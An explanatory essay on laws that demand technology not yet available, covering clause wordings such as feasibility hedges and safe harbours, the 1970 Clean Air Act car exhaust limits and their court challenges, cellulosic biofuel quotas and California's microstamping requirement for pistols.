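# Laws that demand technology engineers cannot yet deliver

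## What a law can do when the technology does not exist

Legislatures sometimes require a technical result that engineers cannot yet produce, or cannot produce reliably. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress demanded cuts in car exhaust that no device on the market could deliver. The catalytic converter came into use afterwards. Legislators have since made similar demands in laws on motor fuel, handguns, telephone networks, encrypted messages, children's use of websites, AI-generated content, hiring software and the most capable AI models.

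A technology-forcing standard is a binding requirement, usually with a deadline, that lawmakers set beyond existing technology to make industry develop new technology. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007), a study of the US car industry, describes two forms. A government can set a level of performance that current technology cannot reach, or it can require firms to adopt a specific technology that nobody has finished developing. The two forms can overlap. In 1969 US officials proposed a car safety rule that specified only how much harm a crash dummy might suffer, but the Secretary of Transportation made it clear to carmakers that he meant airbags.

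American courts have accepted the approach, despite an old maxim that the law does not require impossibilities. In Union Electric v. EPA (1976), a power company objected that a state could shut down a plant for exceeding a limit that no commercially feasible equipment could meet. The Supreme Court upheld the Clean Air Act anyway, according to Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016).

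### One duty, four wordings

Most laws that require technology that doesn't exist yet are less strict than that, because of a few words in the text. Suppose a legislature wants online services to keep out children under 16, but there is no reliable way to tell a user's age. It could write the duty in any of these forms.

| Clause type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Technology-forcing standard | From 1 January 2030, people under 16 may hold no more than 1 in 1,000 accounts on the service. |
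| Feasibility hedge | The service must keep people under 16 from holding accounts, as far as technically feasible. |
| Effort safe harbour | A service that takes reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts complies with this law. |
| Process standard | The service must assess every year how people under 16 obtain accounts, and publish a plan to prevent it. |

Under the first wording, the firm has to prove that it met a numerical target, and evidence of how hard it tried does not help. If no adequate age check exists by 2030, the firm pays fines, closes accounts in bulk or leaves the country, and its adult users lose the service too. In practice the burden may shift again, because a legislature that faces the closure of a popular service can postpone the deadline, and firms know this. The research review in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*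 (2018), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to respond to a rule by innovating, including a credible threat of enforcement and a low chance that higher authorities will make the regulator back down.

If a law requires only what is technically feasible, a firm has to prove that it did as much as the technology allows. If better technology never arrives, the firm has to do nothing more, and children and their parents bear the harm.

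Under an effort safe harbour, compliance depends on what the firm did, so a regulator who finds thousands of twelve-year-olds on the service has grounds for suspicion but has not yet shown a breach. Children again bear the risk of failure, and the firm may have to do less than under a hedge, since reasonable steps can fall well short of everything feasible. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts takes this form. Platforms must demonstrate that they took reasonable steps, and neither children nor parents face penalties, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*. Firms can still face legal action under such a duty. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in October 2026 that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

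Under the process standard, a firm only has to show that the assessment and the plan exist. It complies even if children keep opening accounts, and the public may never find out how many do.

### Measuring the result or inspecting the procedure

The 1-in-1,000 rule is also a performance standard, which sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Performance standards apply to the firm's output, rules that prescribe a device apply to its actions, and process standards, which the paper calls "management-based regulation", apply to its planning. Coglianese and Lazer argue that process standards suit problems where government cannot cheaply measure the output and firms differ too much for one prescribed device to fit them all.

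That describes much digital technology, but process standards vary widely in how much they demand. US meat plants must identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set limits for each point and keep records. Government inspectors can also take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation whatever its plan contains. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act demands much less. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must write a plan to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the Act does not require firms to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them.

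Cary Coglianese argued in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that a performance standard is only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official laboratory test because their onboard computers apparently detected the test equipment. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied. Makers of truck engines faced similar accusations in the 1990s. A test can also mislead without any cheating. The first American airbags protected dummies the size of an average man, as the standard required, but killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes.

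Under an age limit, a regulator cannot directly measure what share of accounts belongs to children, because nobody can reliably establish users' ages. It can survey children or use test accounts instead, but these methods are less precise.

### Three kinds of infeasibility

Engineers who say "it cannot be done" may mean that nobody has built the thing yet. In that case, money and a deadline may help, as they have before. Lee and colleagues cite manufacturers' response to the bans on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The manufacturers switched to other propellants and introduced new pump sprays that cost less than the cans they replaced.

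It can also mean that the technology exists but is too inaccurate or too expensive to do the job. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 500,000 are under 16, and its age check gets 5 percent of people wrong in each group. The check lets through 25,000 children. It also shuts out 475,000 users who are old enough, as many as the children it correctly stops. The service would still break the 1-in-1,000 rule, since 25,000 children among about 9 million remaining accounts is nearly three times the limit. A stricter setting would catch more children but shut out more older users. Better engineering can reduce both errors, but somebody still has to decide how many wrongly excluded users are acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

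Two requirements can also conflict, so that meeting one defeats the other. A legislature might order a service to verify every user's age and also forbid it to collect anything that identifies a user. If every available check relies on an identity document or a face, the firm cannot satisfy both rules, and a deadline only forces it to choose which one to break. This conflict may be temporary, because somebody may invent a check that reveals only a user's age, in which case the problem was of the first kind. Other conflicts are permanent. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a 2017 mathematical result that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

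Guha and colleagues add that experts sometimes disagree about what the goal means in technical terms. Proposals to require every AI system to explain its predictions face all the difficulties Guha and colleagues identify: existing methods struggle to explain the most advanced systems, specialists dispute which methods count, and explainable systems may be less accurate. They warn that rules that ignore such constraints risk becoming "window dressing".

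### Why regulators struggle to tell them apart

Regulators can't tell these cases apart by industry's objection, which is the same in each. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can usually work out how to reach a given result more cheaply than government can, and they note that the firm has no motive to share what it knows. A feasibility hedge gives the firm a reason to withhold that knowledge, since demonstrating a working method raises its own legal duty. Yet the regulator needs the knowledge to set a sensible standard. Lee and colleagues write that the regulator must understand the technology it hopes to force and judge how inventive the industry is. If it judges badly, it may force a technology that is needlessly costly or that misses the goal.

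Outside assessments are of limited help. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a five-level scale for technical feasibility, from requirements that are "largely unimplementable with current technology" to requirements that are all feasible "with current or near-future technology". A low score is a reasonable warning, but it may not distinguish a requirement that awaits an invention from one that contradicts another rule. Judging what is "near-future" also requires a forecast that the firms are best placed to make. Suppliers and competitors are often better sources than the firm that objects, because they may have something to sell. This fits ITIF's conditions, which include a competitive industry, an open exchange of information during rule-making and a regulator who knows the industry well.

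Lawmakers who don't know whether a technology will be ready in time have several tools. One is a waiver, which lets a regulator excuse companies from a standard or deadline on conditions set in the law. The 1970 Clean Air Act allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the exhaust standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency carried out technical assessments and held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant a suspension. The waiver thus gave the agency a reason and a forum to review the available technology.

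Postponement is a blunter tool, and it matters who can grant it. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, compared the EPA with the US car safety agency. The safety agency could delay its own deadlines, but the EPA needed an Act of Congress for any delay beyond that single year. Gerard and Lave thought this limit made the EPA's threats more believable and helped to explain why cleaner engines arrived sooner than safer cabins. Lee and colleagues are not fully persuaded and suspect that the two technologies also differed in difficulty.

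A regulator can also publish guidance on how to comply, either informally or as a code of practice, which sets out in detail a recognised way of complying that firms may follow. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, consulted industry and drew on a government-sponsored trial of age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range) before it set out which steps count as reasonable, according to its *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*. With accreditation, an official body tests a technology and certifies that it is good enough before anyone has to use it. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use technology accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy, or to use its "best endeavours to develop or source" technology against child abuse material that meets those standards.

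### How strict is "reasonable"?

English contract cases give a rough guide to the strength of phrases such as "best endeavours". In Rhodia v Huntsman (2007), the judge, whom Pinsent Masons quote, thought that someone who owes reasonable endeavours has probably done enough after trying "one reasonable course", while best endeavours probably means trying every such course. A promise of best endeavours can require a party to lose money. Blackpool Airport had promised its best endeavours to promote the airline Jet2's low-cost flights, and HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) explains that the court held, by a majority, that the airport had to open outside normal hours even though this was unprofitable. But the lower court in the same dispute had treated the meaning of such phrases as a matter of context, according to New Law Journal's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool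 Airport Ltd* (2011), and a court interpreting a safety statute need not follow these contract cases.

"State of the art" refers to the quality of the available technology, regardless of the firm's effort. EU data protection law uses the phrase, and the European Data Protection Board interpreted it in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Drawing on a 1978 German constitutional case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the board suggested a scale with three levels, with generally accepted rules of technology at the bottom, the state of the art in the middle, and existing scientific knowledge and research at the top. It identifies the state of the art with the most effective technology on the market. A firm under this duty must therefore do better than common practice but need not turn laboratory research into a product. Where the market offers nothing,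 the duty does not require the firm to invent a solution, while a duty of best endeavours to develop technology at least obliges it to try.

What these words require can change as technology improves. The EDPB calls the state of the art a "dynamic concept" and warns that a firm can fall out of compliance by failing to keep up. It says firms may consider cost when choosing among effective measures, but may not use cost as an excuse for having none. "Reasonable steps" can tighten too. Once a cheap and accurate age check is on sale, a service that still asks users to type in a birth date will find it hard to call that reasonable. A soft clause can therefore become stricter without a vote in the legislature if somebody develops a better product, but the clause itself gives the firms it binds little reason to develop one.

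### How to tell whether a law worked

The first question about any of these laws is whether technology that meets the requirement came into use. Prototypes and products that meet an easier requirement do not count. Compliance was box-ticking if firms produced the required documents or took the required steps but the outcome the law was meant to improve did not measurably change.

It also matters who took the measurements. Regulators missed the Volkswagen deception for years, until a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. A firm's own figures may be accurate, but nobody can know until someone else checks them. Where no outsider has measured a law's effect, the effect is unknown, which doesn't mean the law failed.

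It is harder to show that a law caused the technology, because firms might have developed it anyway and nobody can observe what they would have done without the law. As a partial check, Lee and colleagues counted successful patent applications for emission control and car safety from 1970 to 1998 and compared the counts with how strict the rules had been in earlier years. Their previous work had suggested that the exhaust rules did drive invention. Patent counts are an imperfect guide, since an invention may never reach a car. Other clues are the timing of investment and whether firms behaved differently in places without the law. Even when a law clearly had an effect, it may explain only part of the technology's development. The Equitable Growth study concludes that carmakers would probably not have tackled emissions without regulation, but that from the 1980s engineers pursued computer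 control of the engine as an interesting problem in itself.

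## Car exhaust limits in the US Clean Air Act of 1970

Through most of the 1960s, American regulators asked carmakers only for exhaust controls that already existed, which gave inventors little reason to develop new ones. In California, which limited car exhaust before the federal government did, independent firms developed four devices, but the carmakers used none of them. According to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), the carmakers had insisted they needed more time but then introduced their own controls surprisingly quickly, and many of the independent developers left the field. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. They settled, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare's timeline of air quality policy, the settlement barred them from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission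 limits.

In 1970 Congress decided to set limits on car exhaust before the technology to meet them existed. "If you don't fix these standards, you won't get the maximum effort," Senator Cooper argued, according to a report in the Congressional Record. Cooper added that cars lasted about ten years on average, so cleaner models would take a decade to have their full effect.

### The limits and the penalty

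The Act that Congress passed in December 1970 limited three pollutants in car exhaust. From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the rules for 1970 models allowed. From model year 1976, they also had to emit at least 90 percent less nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, than the average the EPA measured in 1971 cars that faced no limit on nitrogen oxides. Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first.

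The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Because 1970 models already had some controls, the cuts from uncontrolled levels were deeper than 90 percent. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*, a study for California's air regulator, put an uncontrolled car's emissions at 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 90 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Both limits were about 95 percent lower.

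A carmaker could not sell a new car without an EPA certificate that it met the limits. The maximum fine for selling a car without one was $10,000, ten times the previous maximum and more than most new cars cost at the time. Actual fines could be far smaller. Chrysler paid $3,700 for illegally selling 37 cars, or $100 each, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (1979). For a large manufacturer, the serious threat was losing the right to sell its cars.

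### The catalytic converter before 1970

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system that contains a catalyst, typically platinum or a related metal, which speeds up chemical reactions without itself changing. As hot exhaust passes over the catalyst, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. A converter that does only this is called a two-way or oxidation catalyst. A three-way converter also breaks nitrogen oxides down into nitrogen and oxygen. Doing both at once is much harder, because carbon monoxide needs spare oxygen to burn, while nitrogen oxides break down only when there is very little. The engine therefore has to keep air and fuel constantly in almost exactly the right proportion, which the mechanical carburettors of 1970 could not do.

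The other obstacle was lead, which refiners added to petrol to stop engines knocking. Lead bonds to the catalyst and stops it working. An inventor named Houdry had already devised a catalytic converter for cars, but it did not work with leaded petrol and nobody had tested it in freezing cold or extreme heat, according to an article on e-mc2.gr. Prospects improved when Engelhard, a catalyst maker, found that converters would survive on unleaded fuel.

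The chemistry of catalytic converters worked in 1970, but nobody had a converter that could last 50,000 miles in an ordinary car, and filling stations did not reliably sell fuel that would not damage it. Money and a deadline could help make converters more durable, but no carmaker could change the fuel supply alone. In December 1972, the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. According to Equitable Growth's history of the episode, the government, the oil industry and the car industry had to negotiate the change, and none of them liked the result.

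### How to get an extra year

The 1970 Act called its waiver a suspension. The procedure had several steps:

1. Any manufacturer could apply from January 1972 for the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits, and from January 1973 for nitrogen oxides.
2. The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days.
3. It could grant the suspension only if four conditions held. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The applicant had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply, and to have established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough. Finally, a study by the National Academy of Sciences, along with other information, must not have indicated that the technology was available.
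4. If the EPA granted a suspension, it had to set interim limits at the same time, reflecting the greatest reduction achievable with available technology, with some allowance for cost.
5. The suspension lasted one year, and the EPA could not extend it.

The good-faith condition gave carmakers a reason to fund research even if they expected to miss the deadline. The Academy's role was unusual because an outside scientific body could in effect block a suspension but could not grant one. Under the fourth step, a company that won a suspension still had to install the best controls available, so the suspension did not restore the old limits.

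Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA held hearings in April with carmakers and makers of control devices, and refused all five applications in May. The companies took the agency to court.

### *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*

The federal appeals court in Washington decided the case, and its opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) is still a good guide to how a judge can assess a technology that does not quite exist. The EPA had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but thought the larger manufacturers might succeed if they could replace catalysts, average emissions across the cars they built and rely on low-lead fuel.

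The EPA had based its refusal of the suspension on a forecast. It took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to predict emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass easily at 0.24 grams with the EPA's factor but fail at 0.75 grams with the Academy's. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising type of catalyst, so the EPA took the performance of Engelhard converters, mostly in Ford cars, and applied it to a General Motors engine. The court observed that the prediction was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

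General Motors had argued that "available" meant available in 1972. The judges disagreed, because engineers could keep improving the technology during the two years when factories prepared for production. The EPA could therefore rely on a reasonable forecast, but not on a "crystal ball" inquiry.

The court then divided the burden of proof between the companies and the EPA. The companies bore it first because they held the test data, but they had to show only that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. The judges thought the EPA had come close to demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt. Once the companies had produced test results that pointed to failure, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The agency lost because it had not explained several of its assumptions or estimated its margin of error.

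The court's decision reflected a judgement about whether it would be worse to wrongly refuse a suspension of the limits or to wrongly grant one. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that a wrong refusal could be corrected, since the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them, while a wrong suspension probably could not. The court thought a wrong refusal would be worse. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA refused a suspension and General Motors then failed, the agency would probably relax the limits to a level that General Motors could meet. Ford would by then have prepared its factories to build cars that were cleaner but drove worse, and would lose sales for having complied. A wrong suspension would mean one year of somewhat dirtier cars. The Academy expected the effect to be small, because 1974 models would already emit 80 percent less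 hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The court also thought that strict limits might increase pollution for a time if drivers disliked the 1975 models and kept their old cars.

This reasoning depends on the delay lasting only a year. The judges insisted it would, and called the 1976 deadline an absolute judgement of Congress. They may have underestimated how easily one delay leads to another.

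The judges sent the case back to the EPA with a 60-day deadline and suggested interim limits. They did not grant the suspension themselves because the EPA had made no finding on good faith and had not separately examined the public interest. They also ruled that light trucks, which International Harvester made, fell outside the strict 1975 limits. But they were inclined to agree with the EPA that it could enforce the limits on cars even if buyers had fewer models and engines to choose from, so long as the industry could meet basic demand. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate the agency's engineering. He would have required the EPA to let opponents challenge its methods before it decided.

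In April 1973 the EPA suspended the two 1975 limits for a year and set interim ones.

Carmakers could plead infeasibility because Congress had written a procedure for it, but polluters without a waiver clause were less able to do so. In Union Electric v. EPA, a power company challenged the EPA's approval of a state plan for cleaner air under a different part of the same Act. The EPA had to approve such plans if they met eight criteria. The Supreme Court held unanimously that claims of economic or technological infeasibility were "wholly foreign" to those criteria, as quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1976), so the company could not use them to overturn the approval. The agency had to approve a plan to meet the main air quality standards within three years even if success did not appear possible, because the Court regarded that deadline as central to technology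 forcing.

### What happened to each limit

All three limits eventually took effect, but at very different times. The figures below come from Chen and colleagues and are in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit and model year | Federal limit in 1975 | Original limit in force nationally | Original limit in force in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 | 1977 |
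| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers | 1994 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 | 1982 |

The interim limits of 1975 were much weaker than the originals but still cut permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide roughly in half compared with 1974. Most companies needed converters to comply. Only 15 percent of 1975 models did without one, mainly cars from small foreign manufacturers such as Mazda and Honda. Honda had developed a cleaner-burning engine. Chrysler distrusted converters and used an electronic system that burned a thinner fuel mixture, until stricter limits forced it to change in 1977.

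The interim limits were supposed to last a year but stayed in force through model year 1979. Fuel prices rose after the 1973 oil embargo, and in early 1975 President Ford asked Congress to change the emission rules as part of an energy bill, according to a draft statement attached to Leppert's *Auto Emission Standards* (1975), a White House memorandum. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported at the time that the EPA was also investigating whether the new converters emitted harmful amounts of sulphuric acid. Congress amended the Act in 1977, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists the adjusted car limits among the main changes.

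The original hydrocarbon limit took effect nationwide in 1980. California had imposed the same limit in 1977, the year Congress postponed it for the rest of the country. By then it was hard to argue that the hydrocarbon limit alone was technically impossible. However, California allowed more carbon monoxide than the 1970 Act did, and a car is easier to design when only one limit is very strict.

The original carbon monoxide limit returned in 1981, but the EPA let about a third of petrol cars in that model year and the next emit up to 7 grams. The full limit applied to every new car only from 1983. California, usually described as the stricter regulator, was more lenient than the federal government on this pollutant from 1980 onwards and kept its limit at 7 grams until 1993.

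Nitrogen oxides took much longer to control, partly because of how they form. According to Equitable Growth, they appear only at combustion temperatures above about 1,600 degrees Celsius, and engineers had spent the 1960s raising temperatures to burn off hydrocarbons. Lowering the temperature risked increasing hydrocarbon emissions again. Engineers tried cooling the combustion by feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine once it was hot, but this did not reduce nitrogen oxides enough. The three-way converter did better, and most manufacturers adopted it by 1981, along with sensors and computers to control the fuel mixture. In 1977, Congress set a limit of 1.0 gram from 1981 instead of restoring the original 0.4 grams. The national limit reached 0.4 grams only in 1994, 18 years late, though California's reached it in 1982.

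The EPA certified new models by testing samples under controlled conditions, so a legal limit does not show how clean cars were on the road. Measurements of the air are better evidence of the final result. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019) cites EPA figures up to 2015 that show average carbon monoxide down 86 percent, nitrogen dioxide down 60 percent and ozone, the main component of smog, down 32 percent. Rules for power plants and factories also contributed to these declines, but pollution fell even as the economy and the population grew.

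### Why the carmakers responded

In 2002, Gerard and Lave attributed the car industry's response to the exhaust limits mainly to the EPA's credibility, and they returned to the limits in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005). Lee and colleagues point out that Gerard and Lave's comparison with airbags assumes the industry had a workable technology in time in both cases. They object that introducing a device is only a first step, and that carmakers and their suppliers still had to develop it together into a reliable system.

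Spending patterns partly support Gerard and Lave. Ford and General Motors usually spent about 3 percent of revenue on research and development, but they spent more in 1973 and 1974 to prepare for the new limits. Chrysler spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as its two larger rivals, and some suspected it of stalling. If so, stalling did it no lasting harm, since the limits were postponed anyway and Chrysler could install converters later.

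Probably no one believed the law's most extreme threat, that the EPA would shut down the car industry, on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use that power, and Senator Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had said that Congress would step in first. A more believable threat was that the EPA would grant a suspension and demand the best available controls, which is what it did. That may be why converters arrived on time even though the original limits were delayed. If so, the waiver clause strengthened the law by giving the EPA a penalty it could actually impose.

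California's contribution is harder to separate from the statute's. The state limited exhaust from 1966, two years before the federal government did, and its market was so large that carmakers could almost treat its rules as national. Its stricter limits let engineers try new controls on part of the fleet first, which probably mattered most for nitrogen oxides. But California misjudged what was possible in 1990, when it ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. It had to scale the rule back when they could not make the vehicles at a reasonable price, and the National Academies describe the episode as overreach.

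Suppliers such as Engelhard and the glassmaker Corning did much of the work on the converter. They could have done so before 1970, but they had few customers, as California's independent inventors had found. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay extra for a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. The Act meant that every large carmaker needed a converter or something equivalent. It also gave the EPA another source of information. The agency ordered catalyst and reactor manufacturers to hand over their results, which covered 116 of the 500 test cars, and it criticised carmakers for not working closely with suppliers.

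The Act is the most likely cause of the catalytic converter's arrival in 1975. California had not required converters before then, and suppliers depended on demand from carmakers, who had shown little interest. The Act is less clearly responsible for the three-way converter, because by 1981 fuel economy rules and advances in electronics were also changing engine design.

### What the industry predicted

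In 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" It claimed that car exhaust was less of a health problem than people thought, and that further controls would cost the country $10 billion and probably increase fuel consumption. According to an article republished by Resilience, Ford told Congress in 1970 that, under the proposed limits, it could not continue producing cars after 1 January 1975 with "the technology as we know it today". In 1973 Chrysler and the oil company Mobil took out full-page newspaper advertisements against the limits.

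Ford's warning was not quite wrong, even though the company kept producing cars, because it had referred to the technology of 1970, and by 1975 it had better technology and easier limits. The Academy and the D.C. Circuit had also found, on the evidence of 1972, that the carmakers had a good case. But the industry underestimated how quickly the technology would improve once carmakers had to invest in it.

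Heinen's prediction about fuel was wrong, at least for the first converters. Other ways of meeting the 1975 limits would have made cars burn more fuel, and some companies chose converters for that reason. Two studies cited by Chen and colleagues estimate that the converter saved buyers of 1975 cars between $65 and $310 overall, in 2002 dollars, including fuel and maintenance. The three-way systems were more expensive. Estimates of the total cost of emission controls on a 1981 car range from about $875 to $1,350 in the same dollars, and costs fell slightly afterwards.

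The EPA later compared forecasts of such costs with what companies spent. Most of its own estimates were within 20 percent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' estimates ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. The agency was assessing its own forecasts, and outsiders cannot easily check the comparison because carmakers rarely publish their costs.

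## Cellulosic fuel quotas and microstamped handguns

In 2007 Congress and California each passed a law demanding technology that industry did not deliver. Congress required companies that sell petrol and diesel in the United States to buy growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from fibrous plant material such as switchgrass and farm waste. Most American biofuel was ethanol from corn, whose starch breaks down easily into sugars that yeast can ferment. Cellulose, the stiff material in stalks and wood, is much harder to break down, and nobody was turning it into fuel on a commercial scale. California required new pistol models to stamp an identifying code on every cartridge they fired.

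### Quotas for a fuel that did not exist

The federal law set a quota for each year up to 2022. The figures below are in millions of gallons.

| Year | Quota in the 2007 law | EPA's projection | Fuel produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.7 | about 0.02 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | more than 600, nearly all biogas |

The law measures fuel by its energy content, with a gallon of ethanol as the unit. The EPA's first three projections are in ordinary gallons, so they look slightly smaller than they would in the law's unit.

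Congress had foreseen a shortfall and included a way to lower the quota each year. By 30 November, the EPA had to project how much cellulosic fuel producers would make the following year, based on an estimate from the government's Energy Information Administration. If the projection fell below the quota, the EPA had to cut the quota to match. For 2012, the EPA cut it by about 98 percent. Fuel companies did not have to apply for this relief, as carmakers had to for their extra year.

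### Why the court rejected an optimistic forecast

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged the 2012 projection in the D.C. Circuit, which had reviewed the EPA's exhaust forecasts forty years earlier. The court decided the case, *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in 2013.

The two agencies reached different totals for the same fuel plants. The Energy Information Administration assumed that a commercial plant would run at 25 percent of capacity in its first year. The EPA relied on the start-up dates that the plants' owners expected, although owners had also predicted substantial output for 2011 and then produced nothing. The judges accepted that the EPA had to use producers' information and could depart somewhat from the other agency's estimate. But they objected to its purpose, because the EPA had deliberately preferred the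 risk of guessing too high, writing that its quota "helps drive the production" of fuel and that a low figure might depress the market.

The D.C. Circuit held that a "projected volume" is a prediction of what will actually happen. The reset existed to keep refiners from having to buy fuel that nobody had made or pay fines for not buying it, and an inflated projection would defeat that purpose. The EPA pointed out that a refiner could carry a shortfall into the next year, but one that did so in 2010 would have found no fuel in 2011 either.

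The EPA also invoked earlier rulings that let agencies base standards on future technology if they identified the main steps remaining and gave plausible reasons to expect success. The judges replied that in those cases the government had pressured the industry with the relevant skills. They paraphrased the EPA's policy here as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were refiners, who could contribute almost nothing to the new fuel except their money.

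The ruling left the quota with little power to force new production. A quota based on an accurate projection covers only the fuel that producers are likely to make anyway. It still guarantees them buyers, which may help them raise money, but refiners lose nothing if nobody builds a plant. The court allowed the EPA to leave the larger quota for all "advanced" biofuels unchanged, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the 490-million-gallon gap. Refiners still had to buy cleaner fuel, but they could buy it from existing industries.

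### How biogas came to count

In July 2014 the EPA decided to count vehicle fuel made from biogas as cellulosic. Biogas is mostly methane, and bacteria give it off as they break down waste in landfills, sewage works and farm digesters. Companies can clean it, compress it and sell it as fuel for trucks and buses. The EPA reasoned that most of what rots in a landfill is paper, wood, garden waste and similar plant material.

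Credited output rose from less than a million gallons in 2013 to more than 30 million in 2014, and biogas has supplied well over 90 percent of the fuel that counts towards the quota since then. The chemistry behind the EPA's decision to count biogas is defensible, and biogas in a truck replaces fossil fuel. But landfill operators were already collecting gas before 2007, and the decision did not help engineers turn switchgrass into liquid fuel. The compliance figures after 2014 could wrongly suggest that they had succeeded. Even with biogas, the EPA's quota for 2022 was about 4 percent of what Congress had set in the law.

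### Could producers have made the fuel?

Cellulosic fuel producers had a strong incentive to deliver because refiners had to buy their fuel. The D.C. Circuit noted that the producers, unlike the refiners, had the expertise and stood to profit. When companies with that incentive forecast millions of gallons and make none, it is probably because their process does not yet work at full scale or costs too much.

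Weak incentives may still have slowed the development of cellulosic fuel. Refiners had no reason to invest in a fuel that would replace some of their own product, and producers seeking loans for new plants could not promise lenders that the quota would keep growing, because the EPA reset it every year. The EPA's worry about a depressed market was therefore reasonable, though the law did not allow the agency to act on it. But a higher projection would not have created any more fuel in 2010 or 2011, when refiners already faced quotas larger than the total supply.

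### A pistol that signs its cartridges

When a semi-automatic pistol fires, its firing pin strikes the base of the cartridge, and the gun then ejects the empty case. In microstamping, a laser first engraves a microscopic code on the tip of the pin, so that the strike presses the code into the case. Police who find the case can then look up the gun without having it. Engineers Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar developed the method in the 1990s while engraving logos on firing pins so that gunmakers could brand spent cases, according to *Why Does the Gun Industry Oppose Microstamping?*, a campaign report from The Smoking Gun.

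California already kept a roster of handgun models that had passed its safety tests, and dealers could sell a new handgun only if its model was on the roster. The 2007 law required every semi-automatic pistol not yet on the roster to carry a code for its make, model and serial number in at least two places inside the gun, and to imprint the code on the cartridge case of each round it fired. The standard was demanding because the law made no allowance for misprints.

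The requirement was to start in 2010, but only if California's Department of Justice certified that the technology was "available to more than one manufacturer unencumbered by any patent restrictions". The department did so in May 2013, in its *Certification of Microstamping Technology pursuant to Penal Code section 31910* (2013). The state's Attorney General explained in court that the certification confirmed only that no patent restricted the technology's use. The requirement took effect without anyone having to show that a pistol could meet it.

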